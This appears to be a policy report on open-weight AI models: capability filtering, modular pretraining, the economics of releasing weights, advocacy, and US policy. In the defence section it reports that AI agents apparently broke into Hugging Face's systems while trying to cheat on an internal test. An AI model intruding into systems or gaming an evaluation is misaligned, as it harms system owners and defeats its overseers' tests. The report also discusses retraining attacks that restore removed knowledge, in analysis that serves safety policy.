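A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if someone includes it in the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models a relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding a form of unlearning prevented them from using the summaries, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the summaries.

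This matters because many models now search the web as they work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model may add little if a person could easily find the answer without it. That reply is fair for single facts but weaker for a long project, where a capable model could find many scattered sources and work out how they fit together.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject might also be bad at searching for information about it. Human experts find better sources than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test. The gpt-oss laboratory tests give this idea some support, because web access did not bring the model up to expert level. Filtering may therefore hinder practical work more than an open-book quiz suggests.

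### Publishing a weaker version

A developer could publish a model that is strong in most subjects and weak in a few dangerous ones, instead of an older or smaller model. With ordinary filtering of the training data, a developer that also wanted a complete version for trusted customers would have to train two models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a way to produce a model with restricted knowledge and a version without it from one training run, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added small removable modules to a neural network, one for each restricted subject. During training, text on virology, for example, always changed the virology module but only sometimes changed the shared parts of the network. Deleting that module after training removed much of the model's ability in virology and left its other abilities largely intact.

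The researchers tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training text, and better when half of that text had no subject labels. This is useful because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

A developer could host the complete model and publish the weights without the dangerous modules. AE Studio, which developed the method with Anthropic, says Dario Amodei cited the work in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If the method works at full scale, companies could withhold the weights of their strongest models and still publish close versions of them.

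People could teach the published version the missing subject, just as they could with a filtered model. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with only about half a million tokens and expect that a larger attack would restore part of what they removed. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

Developers could also publish only part of a model and keep the rest on their servers. Casper and colleagues note that this slows the model down and that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. They also discuss locking a model to approved hardware, and encrypting it so that it works only with the developer's help. Current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Under any of these approaches, users couldn't run the model independently, so the result would be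 a restricted service more than an open release.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Filtering training data suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific facts and techniques described in a fairly small share of documents. A model without that knowledge can still write software, summarise contracts and teach school biology. Some legitimate users, including vaccine researchers, would find the model less useful, but most customers wouldn't notice.

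In cybersecurity, the dangerous skill is much closer to the useful one. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to work out what the code does and where it can go wrong. An attacker needs the model to do almost the same things. Casper and colleagues call the use of filtering on such closely connected abilities an open question.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence that the skills of exploiting and repairing software flaws develop together. In one of Anthropic's tests, it took full control of ten fully patched programs, while the company's earlier models took full control of none. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. If this account is right, removing hacking manuals from the training data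 would have done little to limit the model's ability to attack software.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a researcher's blog post, disputes Anthropic's account. The researcher suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks, which suit automated training well. Anthropic's account is more credible, because the company knows how it trained the model and the researcher was guessing. But even if the researcher is right, the implications for open weights aren't much better. A developer could leave out the attack training, but someone with the weights and enough computing power could add it later.

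The cybersecurity results from Roland and colleagues are inconclusive. Their module learned from research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted similar text rather than whether it could break into a computer. They acknowledge that a dangerous ability may be impossible to separate cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

A developer whose open-weight model crosses a biological threshold can at least plan to filter the next model's training data, and might persuade a cautious reviewer that unskilled attackers couldn't restore the missing knowledge. To limit a model's hacking ability, the developer would probably have to make it worse at programming, one of the main things customers want it for. Written conditions are therefore most likely to force developers to withhold weights because of cybersecurity, but developers will also have the strongest commercial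 reason to relax the cybersecurity conditions.

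## How money pushes developers to release or withhold

A developer whose model meets its safety conditions still has to decide whether publishing the weights is good for business. Most developers that release their best models aren't clearly bound by any written condition, so their decision probably depends more on money.

### What a developer gains and loses

Publishing a model's weights brings in users the developer could not have reached alone. Some of them fix faults or find cheaper ways to run the model, and the developer can use their improvements in its next model. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that language-model researchers became significantly more active after Meta released LLaMA. A popular open model can also attract staff and investors.

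The main cost of releasing a model's weights is lost hosting revenue. Any company with enough chips can then sell access to the model, so the developer has to share its customers or cut its prices. Rivals can also build on the model. Charging other hosts could recover some of the money, but it requires contracts that expose the developer to more legal risk.

The cost of training a model shouldn't affect whether the developer releases its weights, because the money is already spent, but it does affect whether the developer can afford the next model. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that a company hosting downloaded weights avoids the research costs. The host still pays for computing every time a customer uses the model.

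Alder and Birch are the invented companies from the earlier example. Alder has the world's strongest model, while Birch's is only about as good as the open-weight models customers can already download. The table gives invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting profit if it withholds | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hosting profit if it releases | 400 | 80 |
| Licence fees from other hosts | 100 | 40 |
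| Outside improvements and recruits | 80 | 60 |
| Cost of helping rivals | −150 | −20 |
| Legal costs | −30 | −20 |
| Total if it releases | 400 | 140 |
| Better choice | Withhold | Release |

Alder would lose 600 in hosting profit because it has been selling something nobody else could offer. Birch would lose only 20, because its customers already had good alternatives, and it would gain more than that in other ways.

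Now suppose Birch catches up with Alder. Its best choice depends on what else it owns.

| Birch after catching up | Total if it withholds | Total if it releases | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough chips for all its customers | 400 | 220 | Withhold |
| Has chips for only a third of them | 130 | 170 | Release |
| Has enough chips, and also earns 250 renting computers to people who run the model | 400 | 470 | Release |

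A company can have good commercial reasons to release the weights of a near-frontier model if it can't serve everyone who wants to use the model, or if it sells something people need to run it.

### Meta and the value of free models

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink, so an ink company may gain by giving printers away.

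Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in a public letter in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Meta made its money from advertising in its apps, and it needed AI models to improve those apps. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, having seen Apple's rules limit what Meta could build for phones. He expected that if many companies used Llama, they would develop cheaper ways to run it, which would benefit Meta too. He compared this with Meta's decision to publish its data-centre designs, which he said had saved the company billions of dollars once suppliers adopted them. Because AI was so competitive, he thought Meta would not lose a large advantage by giving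 away any one model.

By 2026 two of these arguments had weakened. Meta had started selling access to its models. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) describes Muse Spark as a closed model that people paid to use. Publishing a model would now undercut Meta's own sales. It would also give away more than before, because Meta had nearly caught up with the leading developers.

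Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, adds that Meta had spent heavily on its new AI division and needed to reassure investors. Llama had given Meta influence among developers, but rivals had earned more by selling access to closed models. Chang, in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI*, cites reports from the spring, well before October, that Meta planned to offer both open and closed models and might keep some advanced abilities, such as writing code, for the closed ones.

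Meta gave up much less revenue by releasing Muse Spark Open than it would have by releasing Muse Wonder. It already had two stronger hosted models, so customers who wanted its best still had to pay. The free model could take business from companies selling models of similar quality and win back some of the developers who had used Llama. Nolan suggests that openness also gave Meta a political argument for government support. Meta's stated reasons were security and performance, so the commercial explanation is an inference, though a likely one.

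### Companies that sell chips and computing

Nvidia's main business is selling the chips that run AI models, so it benefits from free models. CFi.CN's *开源模型Kimi K3强势崛起 OpenAI担忧利润遭挤压* (2026) reports that experts think strong open models would reduce the leading AI companies' profits but increase total AI use, and with it demand for chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led a joint letter in support of open models that July. OpenAI and Google signed it and Anthropic declined, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026).

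Nvidia also sells chips to companies that keep their models closed. OpenAI's head of strategic futures warned in July that open-weight models could make the leading developers less willing to invest. Nvidia gains from open models only if they create more demand for chips than they take away.

Amazon rents out computers through its cloud service, where many large companies already keep their data and software. They will probably run Ergo there too, although anyone can run it elsewhere. Ergo may also have improved Amazon's bargaining position. In August, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, Moonshot AI was asking each of the three cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from services based on Kimi K3. A cloud company with a good open model of its own has less need to accept such terms.

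Cloud companies can profit from open models without training any. IBM signed a $240 million deal with Together AI in August to build computing clusters on IBM's cloud, according to ifeng's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026). Together AI offers models from developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

Owning a cloud service can also be a reason to withhold. If a company's best model runs only on its own cloud, people who want the model have to become cloud customers. Alibaba tried this with its most advanced Qwen models, whereas Amazon let people download Ergo on launch day. So the economics of cloud computing don't by themselves determine whether a company releases its weights.

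### How much businesses use open models

In the survey reported by Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of computing, which 27% mentioned.

Downloads are an even weaker guide to revenue, because one company can download the same model many times without paying anything. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in six months. Google's open models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million. Counts of modified versions also vary. Alibaba reported more than 300,000 based on Qwen, while Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 in a report from the same month.

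There is better evidence that some businesses depend on these models. The coding company Cursor, valued at $29.3 billion in November 2025, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model partly from Kimi K2.5. In a Taipei Times column, Catherine Thorbecke also cites an estimate by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that, among start-ups seeking the firm's money and using open models, about 80% were using Chinese ones. The estimate doesn't cover start-ups that use only closed models.

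Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and ability. This makes releasing weights more attractive for Meta and Amazon, even when a Chinese company already has a better open model.

Moonshot AI shows that a company can release the weights of its best model and still sell access to it. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* puts its annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June. Kimi K3 then increased demand further, and Sacra puts revenue for 2026 at $1 billion. There is no way to know how much Moonshot would have earned if it had kept K3 closed. These amounts are also small compared with what the leading developers have at stake. Anthropic estimated that it gave up several hundred million dollars just by cutting off users in China.

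### Whether developers close as they near the frontier

Habibi gives the clearest statistical evidence that better models are less likely to be open. Among the major language models he compared on the same test, each ten-point lead over the best existing open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would publish the new model's weights. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other for-profit developers.

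Habibi's explanation is that improvements made by outsiders are worth more to a company with many products, which can use the improved model in all of them, than to a start-up that mainly sells access to its models. He expects the effect to reverse for a company so dominant that outsiders could add little to its own research. His results fit the incentives in the Alder and Birch example, but they are correlations, and he finished the study in January 2025, before most of the strong Chinese releases.

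*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) assumes that companies become less open as they catch up, because its equations include a cost of openness that rises as a model's quality approaches the frontier. All 95 models in the study were open, so it can't show that the assumption is true.

One paper estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and that long-term gains cover the rest, as developers learn from outsiders' work and build better models. That conclusion depends on the assumption that companies chose the most profitable level of openness. The figures could be the same if a company published out of principle or to please its government.

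The relation between competition and openness may not be simple either. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a customer that gets better at using one developer's model with practice. If the customer learns slowly, it will probably leave for a rival soon, so the developer opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can. If the customer learns faster, the developer can keep it, and limits openness so that switching stays difficult. If the customer learns faster still, it has a strong reason to stay, so the developer can open up again. The paper is theoretical and does not test these predictions against data, and its definition of openness includes documentation and tools as well as weights.

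### The closures of spring 2026 and what followed

In spring 2026, Chinese companies seemed to be starting to withhold weights, as the leading American developers did. Alibaba launched three models without releasing their weights: Qwen3.6-Plus for coding, Qwen3.5-Omni for text, images, audio and video, and an image generator. Z.AI kept GLM-5-Turbo closed.

ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed the shift to the companies' need for money. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.AI. Thorbecke noted that MiniMax and Z.AI now had shareholders to satisfy. Alibaba also faced strong competition in online shopping, its main business, and raised some cloud and storage prices by up to 34%.

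ChinaTalk wrongly expected the best Chinese models to be closed, with open releases coming mainly from companies somewhat behind them. Within months, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 (in July) and Z.AI published GLM-5.3 (in August). By late August Alibaba had also released its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, under a licence that required some large companies to make a separate agreement, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). Unless Alibaba has since introduced a stronger model without releasing its weights, eight of the thirteen leading developers now release their best model, one more than the earlier count.

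Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence against the idea that companies stop releasing weights as they near the frontier. Moonshot AI launched it on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. At launch, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the top.

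Moonshot had unusually strong reasons to publish its models' weights. It kept its first Kimi model closed, and the response was so poor that it decided to open later ones, according to the blog Interconnected. It also lacked computing power, and had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Many foreign companies also don't want to send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Moonshot was in much the same position as Birch was when Birch had caught up but couldn't serve all its customers, so it gave up little by letting others host the model.

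The evidence suggests that a developer is likely to withhold a model's weights when the model is clearly better than the open alternatives and the developer has enough computing power to serve most of the customers who want it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google roughly meet both conditions. Moonshot doesn't, but it would have a much stronger reason to stop publishing its weights if it obtained many more chips and its next model had a clear lead.

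Thorbecke's forecast in April was better than ChinaTalk's. She expected Chinese companies to mix open and closed models and thought they were unlikely to abandon openness, partly because the government approved of it. She said DeepSeek's next release would be an important test, and DeepSeek then published V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence.

ChinaTalk was right that the companies needed more revenue, but they found ways to get it without withholding their weights. DeepSeek raised its peak-hour prices by 350% while leaving V4-Pro free to download. Z.AI raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and API use still grew by 400%. The financial pressure remains, and Moonshot is preparing to go public, so ChinaTalk's forecast could still come true.

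### Ways to publish and still get paid

A developer can delay publishing the weights so that it is the only seller while the model is new and most valuable. Moonshot had 11 days of exclusive sales with K3 and 12 with K3.1 Pro, too few to make much difference to its revenue. Meta's delay protected its sales much better, because it had newer models to sell by the time it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

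Another strategy is to publish small models and sell access to a larger one. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has a permissive licence, and Meta's Muse Glimmer can run on a laptop. These models introduce people to the company's technology and cost it few sales, because customers with difficult tasks still need the larger model. ChinaTalk doubted that small open models could ever pay for the data centres that frontier training requires.

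The newest option is to publish the best model under a licence that makes large companies negotiate. The rules vary a good deal.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Nobody, but very large users must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that host models for others and have total revenue above $20 million a year |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Some large hosting and AI-assistant businesses, with a threshold of $50 million a year |
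| MiniMax M3 | Companies with revenue above $20 million a year |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody |

The threshold in K3's licence applies to the total revenue of a company and its affiliates. A start-up that earns $19 million, all of it from hosting K3, owes Moonshot nothing, but a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before it sells any access to K3. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt.

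If a cloud company earned $100 million from K3 and paid Moonshot the full 30%, Moonshot would receive $30 million without providing any computing. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports that at least ten companies offer K3 and that several run it on their own chips. Most of these companies charge about the same as Moonshot's own service, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so publishing the weights has not yet started the price war a developer might fear. Hosts that owe Moonshot part of their revenue may also have less room to undercut it.

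It is unclear how much money these licences will bring in. In late August Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google were still at an early stage, and the companies hadn't agreed on how to verify customers' usage of K3, though Moonshot had signed similar agreements with some smaller hosts. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of access to AI models, earned about $7.7 million in 2025, far below any of the thresholds. Lambert expects many companies to ignore Meta's terms, and thinks complicated licences are an unnecessary risk for developers trying to win users.

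Charging hosts also makes a developer easier to regulate. Interconnected explains that it is uncertain whether courts would let the government forbid US companies from downloading public weights, because the download might count as an exempt transfer of information. But a revenue-sharing contract is clearly a business transaction, which the government could block under its existing trade and sanctions powers. A single order could therefore end Moonshot's American licence fees, even if people in the United States could still legally download and use the model.

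## How advocates and researchers press for open release

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, and EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer project, publish language models with the training data and code, even though they have much less to sell than Meta or Moonshot AI. Many researchers inside companies share their view that AI should be open and press employers and governments to act on it.

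That view is older than language models. Lambert, who helped build Ai2's OLMo models, traces it to two movements in software. The free software movement, which dates from 1985, holds on ethical grounds that people should control the programs they use and be free to study, change and share them. The open source movement began in 1998 with the practical claim that openness is a better way to build software. People who think openness is a right will probably want the strongest AI models published too, while those who only think it useful can ask whether publishing a particular model would do more good than harm.

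### What advocates want from open models

In October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which 1,821 people eventually signed. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Stella Biderman of EleutherAI; Luca Soldaini of Ai2; and several staff of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society.

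However, a developer could allow scrutiny without giving everyone the weights, by letting chosen researchers examine the model on the developer's own computers. Advocates can reply that the developer would then choose its inspectors and set their terms, as OpenAI did when METR reviewed its tests of gpt-oss. This complaint is fair, but a legal right of access for independent testers would address most of it without also giving criminals the weights.

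Advocates also want other scientists to be able to repeat a developer's work, which takes the training data and code as well as the weights. Ai2 has released all three for OLMo, as have EleutherAI for Pythia and Hugging Face for SmolLM, but these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Someone with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can experiment on the finished model but can't check how Moonshot AI made it.

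Useful ideas can also spread without open weights. In *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert traces one of Kimi K3's methods to research from late 2024. Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Ai2's models use closely related methods. Moonshot AI described its version in a paper, which it could have published without releasing the weights.

Other advocates care most about who controls the technology. Lambert asks how anyone could trust a single group to govern it safely. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.AI, wrote in an internal memo that security comes from broad participation and oversight, not technological barriers. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* notes that Z.AI's models spread around the world because they were free, so Tang benefits from the policy he recommends. Publishing weights takes away a developer's power to cut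 customers off, but it does less to weaken the cloud companies, since few others own enough hardware to run a model with trillions of parameters.

Advocates stress permission as much as price for small languages and poorer countries. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

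Neither project had to wait for a leading company to publish its best model. Similar projects could save money by starting from a strong open-weight model, but for most of them a model several months behind the frontier would work nearly as well as the newest one.

### Defence against attackers

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and moved through them over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the log with hosted frontier models. The hosts' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands.

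The staff then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords and other secrets in the log never left the company.

The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which were trying to cheat on an internal test (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that the US ban on Chinese models that officials were then considering would have denied Hugging Face the model it used.

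This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. It is much weaker evidence that they need the strongest one, since Lambert's ranking of developers by their best models that month put Z.AI only fifth. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A host could have avoided the refusals by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, though Hugging Face would still have had to send the log to the host.

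Dario Amodei disputes the general claim that open models favour defenders. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, he agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to benefit more. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

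His argument is weaker for hacking, because a software company can send a patch to all its customers within days, even if some are slow to install it. This difference seems to be a reason to judge models by what they can do, since a model that is good at finding software flaws and poor at biology might help defenders overall. Amodei would settle such questions by testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

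### Researchers and founders inside companies

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng explained his reasons for openness in unusual detail. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, because secrecy protects a lead only briefly and the company's lasting advantage was its team. He said that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that a company earns respect by contributing, which helps it attract staff. When the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek would later close its models, as OpenAI and Mistral had, Liang said it would not.

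DeepSeek has kept that promise for more than two years, which makes it the best example of a founder's convictions shaping release policy. Liang was unusually free to act on his convictions. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the company, and he had no short-term plans to raise money, so no outside investors could demand that he withhold the models' weights.

Other Chinese developers seem to have had more practical motives. Lambert, who has visited several of them, thinks they first published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback.

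Published work helps researchers find their next job, and they can press an employer for openness by threatening to leave or by refusing to join a company that keeps its work secret. But this pressure has limits, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have built the strongest models while withholding the weights.

The 2023 statement didn't keep Meta open either. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, and LeCun both signed it, but they had left the company by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a hosted model. Neither clearly left over openness, and Meta was already changing its AI strategy for other reasons, but the company lost two senior people who might have argued for releasing the weights.

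The number of people who sign a statement can't show what share of researchers agree with it. Mozilla's 2026 survey asked developers which models they use, not which models companies should publish. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority wanted institutions to review research for possible harms before publishing it. That view is compatible with openness, but not with publishing everything regardless of risk. Researchers' opinions may have changed a good deal since then.

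Many researchers at the leading companies also worry about the pace of progress. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter was not about weights, so its signatories may disagree about releasing them.

### Letters, lobbying and what they changed

The 2023 statement seems to have led few, if any, companies to release a model. Meta had already released Llama 2 that July, and Mistral had released its first model in September. Employees of both companies signed the statement, mainly to defend what their employers already did against regulation that might stop it.

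In 2024, advocates opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. They feared that developers would become liable for altered copies they could not control. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face submitted joint comments, and Mozilla (2024) also published its objections in *Semafor*, *The Hill* and the *San Francisco Examiner*. Earlier that year, in a letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla (2024) had urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" before regulating the publication of open models.

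California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The non-profits' influence on the veto is unclear, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed the bill, and Newsom's main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings. The veto spared companies such as Meta a new legal risk in publishing weights.

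Sam Altman's change of tone in early 2025 could be read as a victory for advocates of open release. On 31 January, a Reddit user asked him whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't the top priority. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss six months later.

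Altman made the remark eleven days after DeepSeek released R1. Advocates had criticised OpenAI's secrecy since GPT-2 in 2019 without changing its policy, but in January 2025 a rival began giving away a model nearly as good as OpenAI's own. OpenAI therefore probably released gpt-oss more because of competition than because of advocates' arguments, and it lost little by doing so because gpt-oss was weaker than the models it sold. Advocates may have had more influence on the terms, since OpenAI chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which they generally prefer.

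The campaign of July 2026 was much larger. Kimi K3 had alarmed officials in Washington, who were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and 21 other organisations published the open letter that Microsoft hosts. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

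None of the first 25 companies to sign the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*), although Meta came close with its hosted Muse models. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer outside the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

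The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They did not promise to publish anything themselves.

Eight of the nine Western companies among the thirteen leading developers signed, counting SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Four of the eight publish the weights of their best models and four withhold them, so a signature is almost no help in predicting whether a developer will release its strongest model.

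Forlini doubts that the campaign's supporters are acting out of conviction. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Replit, a software company that builds on other developers' models, wants cheaper ones. She suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can sell. These motives don't make the campaign's arguments wrong, and Mozilla and EleutherAI had made similar arguments years earlier. But the motives explain how a cause that non-profits had led in 2023 gained the support of more than 200 companies within days.

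The US government debated a ban on publishing weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In these cases, advocates have had more success keeping it legal to publish weights than persuading any leading developer to publish its best model.

### Dean Ball's argument about investment

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected to open-weight models on economic grounds in July 2026. He called them "inherently decelerationist" and was surprised that people who want faster AI progress were so keen on them. According to cloudmagazin (2026), he thought open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do, but considerably slow improvement in the best models.

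The slowdown would happen because developers would have less time to earn back what they spend on training. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a model and earns $1.5 billion a month from it, after running costs, until a free model catches up and the profit disappears. If that takes nine months, the developer earns $13.5 billion and can pay for another model. If it takes four months, it earns $6 billion and loses $4 billion. These figures are invented, but Lambert estimated that Kimi K3 had shortened that lag by a similar amount, from 6–9 months to about 3–5.

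Ball also warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", a phrase Krywko quoted. Lambert thought the phrase caused much of the anger at Ball's post and distracted from the economic point.

One blogger replied in *Open-source communism* that Ball was applying ordinary economic intuitions to a field that has historically behaved differently from other markets. An Axios report gives this some support. It found that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models nearly two weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, so customers evidently don't all leave as soon as a cheaper model gets close. But two weeks is too short to test an argument about investment, which depends on what investors expect over several years.

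Lambert accepted most of Ball's reasoning, including that strong open models would cut the leading developers' profits and make it harder for them to raise money, but he welcomed that result. Here the two disagreed more about how fast the frontier should move than about economics. Lambert thought slower progress at the frontier would give society more time to deal with new dangers, while cheaper models would let more businesses adapt AI to their own work and leave less power with a few companies.

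Lambert, however, would rather have the best models stay hosted, with open-weight models of similar ability following several months later. He thought that releasing the weights of Claude Mythos in July 2026 would have done relatively little harm, but he expected much stronger and riskier models to follow. He also thought that publishing the weights of a model far ahead of all the others would pose serious risks.

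## What the United States government has wanted since 2024

As of early December 2026, no federal law specifically restricts publishing a model's weights. The government has stated what it wants in documents with less force than a law: an agency report in 2024, a White House plan in 2025, an executive order in June 2026, and a testing framework that officials finished that August but did not publish. For most of this period it has encouraged American companies to release weights, but officials have also grown more worried about what people could do with a powerful open-weight model, particularly a Chinese one.

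### The 2024 decision to wait

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report compared three policies: restricting the weights, promoting openness, and monitoring the models while staying ready to act.

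*Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), advised against restricting model weights "at this time" and recommended monitoring instead. The agency concluded that the evidence did not show that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be, and it wanted to preserve the option of restricting the weights of some future models.

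The government would first collect evidence by supporting research and, if appropriate, requiring developers to undergo audits. It would then judge the marginal risk of open-weight models by comparing them with existing technologies, including closed models. If the risk rose, it could restrict access to a model.

NTIA also wanted to measure the release lag, the time between a hosted model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. When a hosted model shows a dangerous ability, the lag is how long officials have to respond before an open-weight model has it too. Raschka estimates the lag is now about three months, which is very little time to test a model, consult the industry and write a rule.

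NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after a developer had built or released a model with a dangerous ability. If the weights had already been published by then, a restriction would come too late.

The report was mildly encouraging for developers deciding in 2024 whether to release their weights. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) presented the agency's advice as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available, and none of the advice was binding. Developers that feared future restrictions also had a reason to publish sooner, since a later rule could not recall weights they had already released.

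In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the Biden order that had commissioned the study. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would scrap the controls.

### The 2025 plan to encourage open models

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI (text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Its reasons include privacy, independence from suppliers and academic research.

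The plan's other reason is foreign policy. Open models could become the standard in parts of business and research worldwide, so the administration saw "geostrategic value" in making sure the leading ones were American. On this view, a free American model is useful to the government even if its developer earns nothing from it.

The administration's measures were modest. It wanted to make it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power without long contracts, and to give researchers more access to private companies' models and data. It also asked NTIA, which had proposed monitoring open models for danger a year earlier, to help persuade small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

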